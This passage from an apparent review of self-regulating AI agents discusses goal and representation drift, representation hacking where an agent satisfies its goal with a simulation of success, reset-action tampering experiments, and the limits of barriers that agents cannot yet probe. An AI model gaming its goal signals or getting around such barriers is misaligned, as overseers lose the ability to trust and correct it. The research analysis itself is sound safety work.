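Hard-wired goals prevent motivation drift and make hacking less likely, but they make representation drift more dangerous, because the goal keeps its original wording while the agent's understanding of the world changes. Herd and colleagues suggest that people are less vulnerable to representation drift because they come to value the things that serve a goal for their own sake. For example, a Christian who loses their faith may still believe in helping the poor. The same flexibility lets people acquire harmful goals and makes a convincing simulation of success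 attractive.

Learning can change what a fixed set-point refers to, but the risk depends on the need. Battery charge has a clear physical meaning, so learning leaves little room to reinterpret it. In Candia-Rivera's framework, the agent also regulates quantities such as its own uncertainty, which a learned model may have to estimate. If that model changes, a locked set-point could direct the agent towards the wrong condition. Even a simple target can go out of date if the agent gets a different type of battery, because a set-point stored in volts may represent a full battery of one type and a nearly empty battery of another.

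In a small experiment by Shkolnikov, freezing behaviour left simulated "bacteria" unable to adapt to a changed sensor. The bacteria steered towards food using controllers with only 20 adjustable numbers. A controller's lifetime ran down 20 times more slowly near food, and when it expired, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over the same body. After the populations had learned to follow a food sensor, Shkolnikov swapped its left and right signals. Frozen populations steered away from the food and spent less than 1% of their time near it, while populations that could keep adapting recovered in all three runs. The experiment froze the learned response to the sensor rather than a set-point, but a locked rule for interpreting a sensor could fail in the same way if a repair changed the sensor's signals.

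Herd and colleagues suggest that the agent could check its interpretation of a goal with particular people. They concede that the agent might misread the definition of who those people are, and that outsiders might exploit that definition to take control. They also recommend judging actions by how well their predicted effects in the world serve the agent's current goals. This takes far more computation than following learned habits, so they suggest reserving it for actions and letting habits guide the agent's thoughts. Preventing representation hacking also requires a goal that a simulation cannot satisfy. The energy account meets this requirement for the battery robot, because it rewards energy stored in the robot's own battery, not the voltage of a borrowed cell.

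### Tests on self-regulating agents

Metoyer's experiment comes close to testing separation. Agents without the reset action usually solved DoorKey and agents with it almost never did, so removing write access prevented the failure in that task. But the agents had no charged cell, technician or software flaw to exploit, so the result does not show how well a barrier holds when an agent can look for ways around it. The same limit applies to Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents, which had no means of tampering.

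The support for redundant sensors is a mathematical proof about linear control systems, which Fawzi and colleagues did not apply to agents that learn from reward. Herd and colleagues rely on argument alone. Candia-Rivera's bounds and audits are part of a framework that has not yet been fully tested empirically.

Shkolnikov's simulated bacteria received no reward and could not observe how much of their lifetime remained, so they were not self-regulating agents in the usual sense. The experiment did not include the authorisation and attribution layers. It demonstrated two of the nine risks that Shkolnikov lists for persistent agents. Shkolnikov marks two others, that an agent's signals are corrupted and that it oversteps its authority, as untested.
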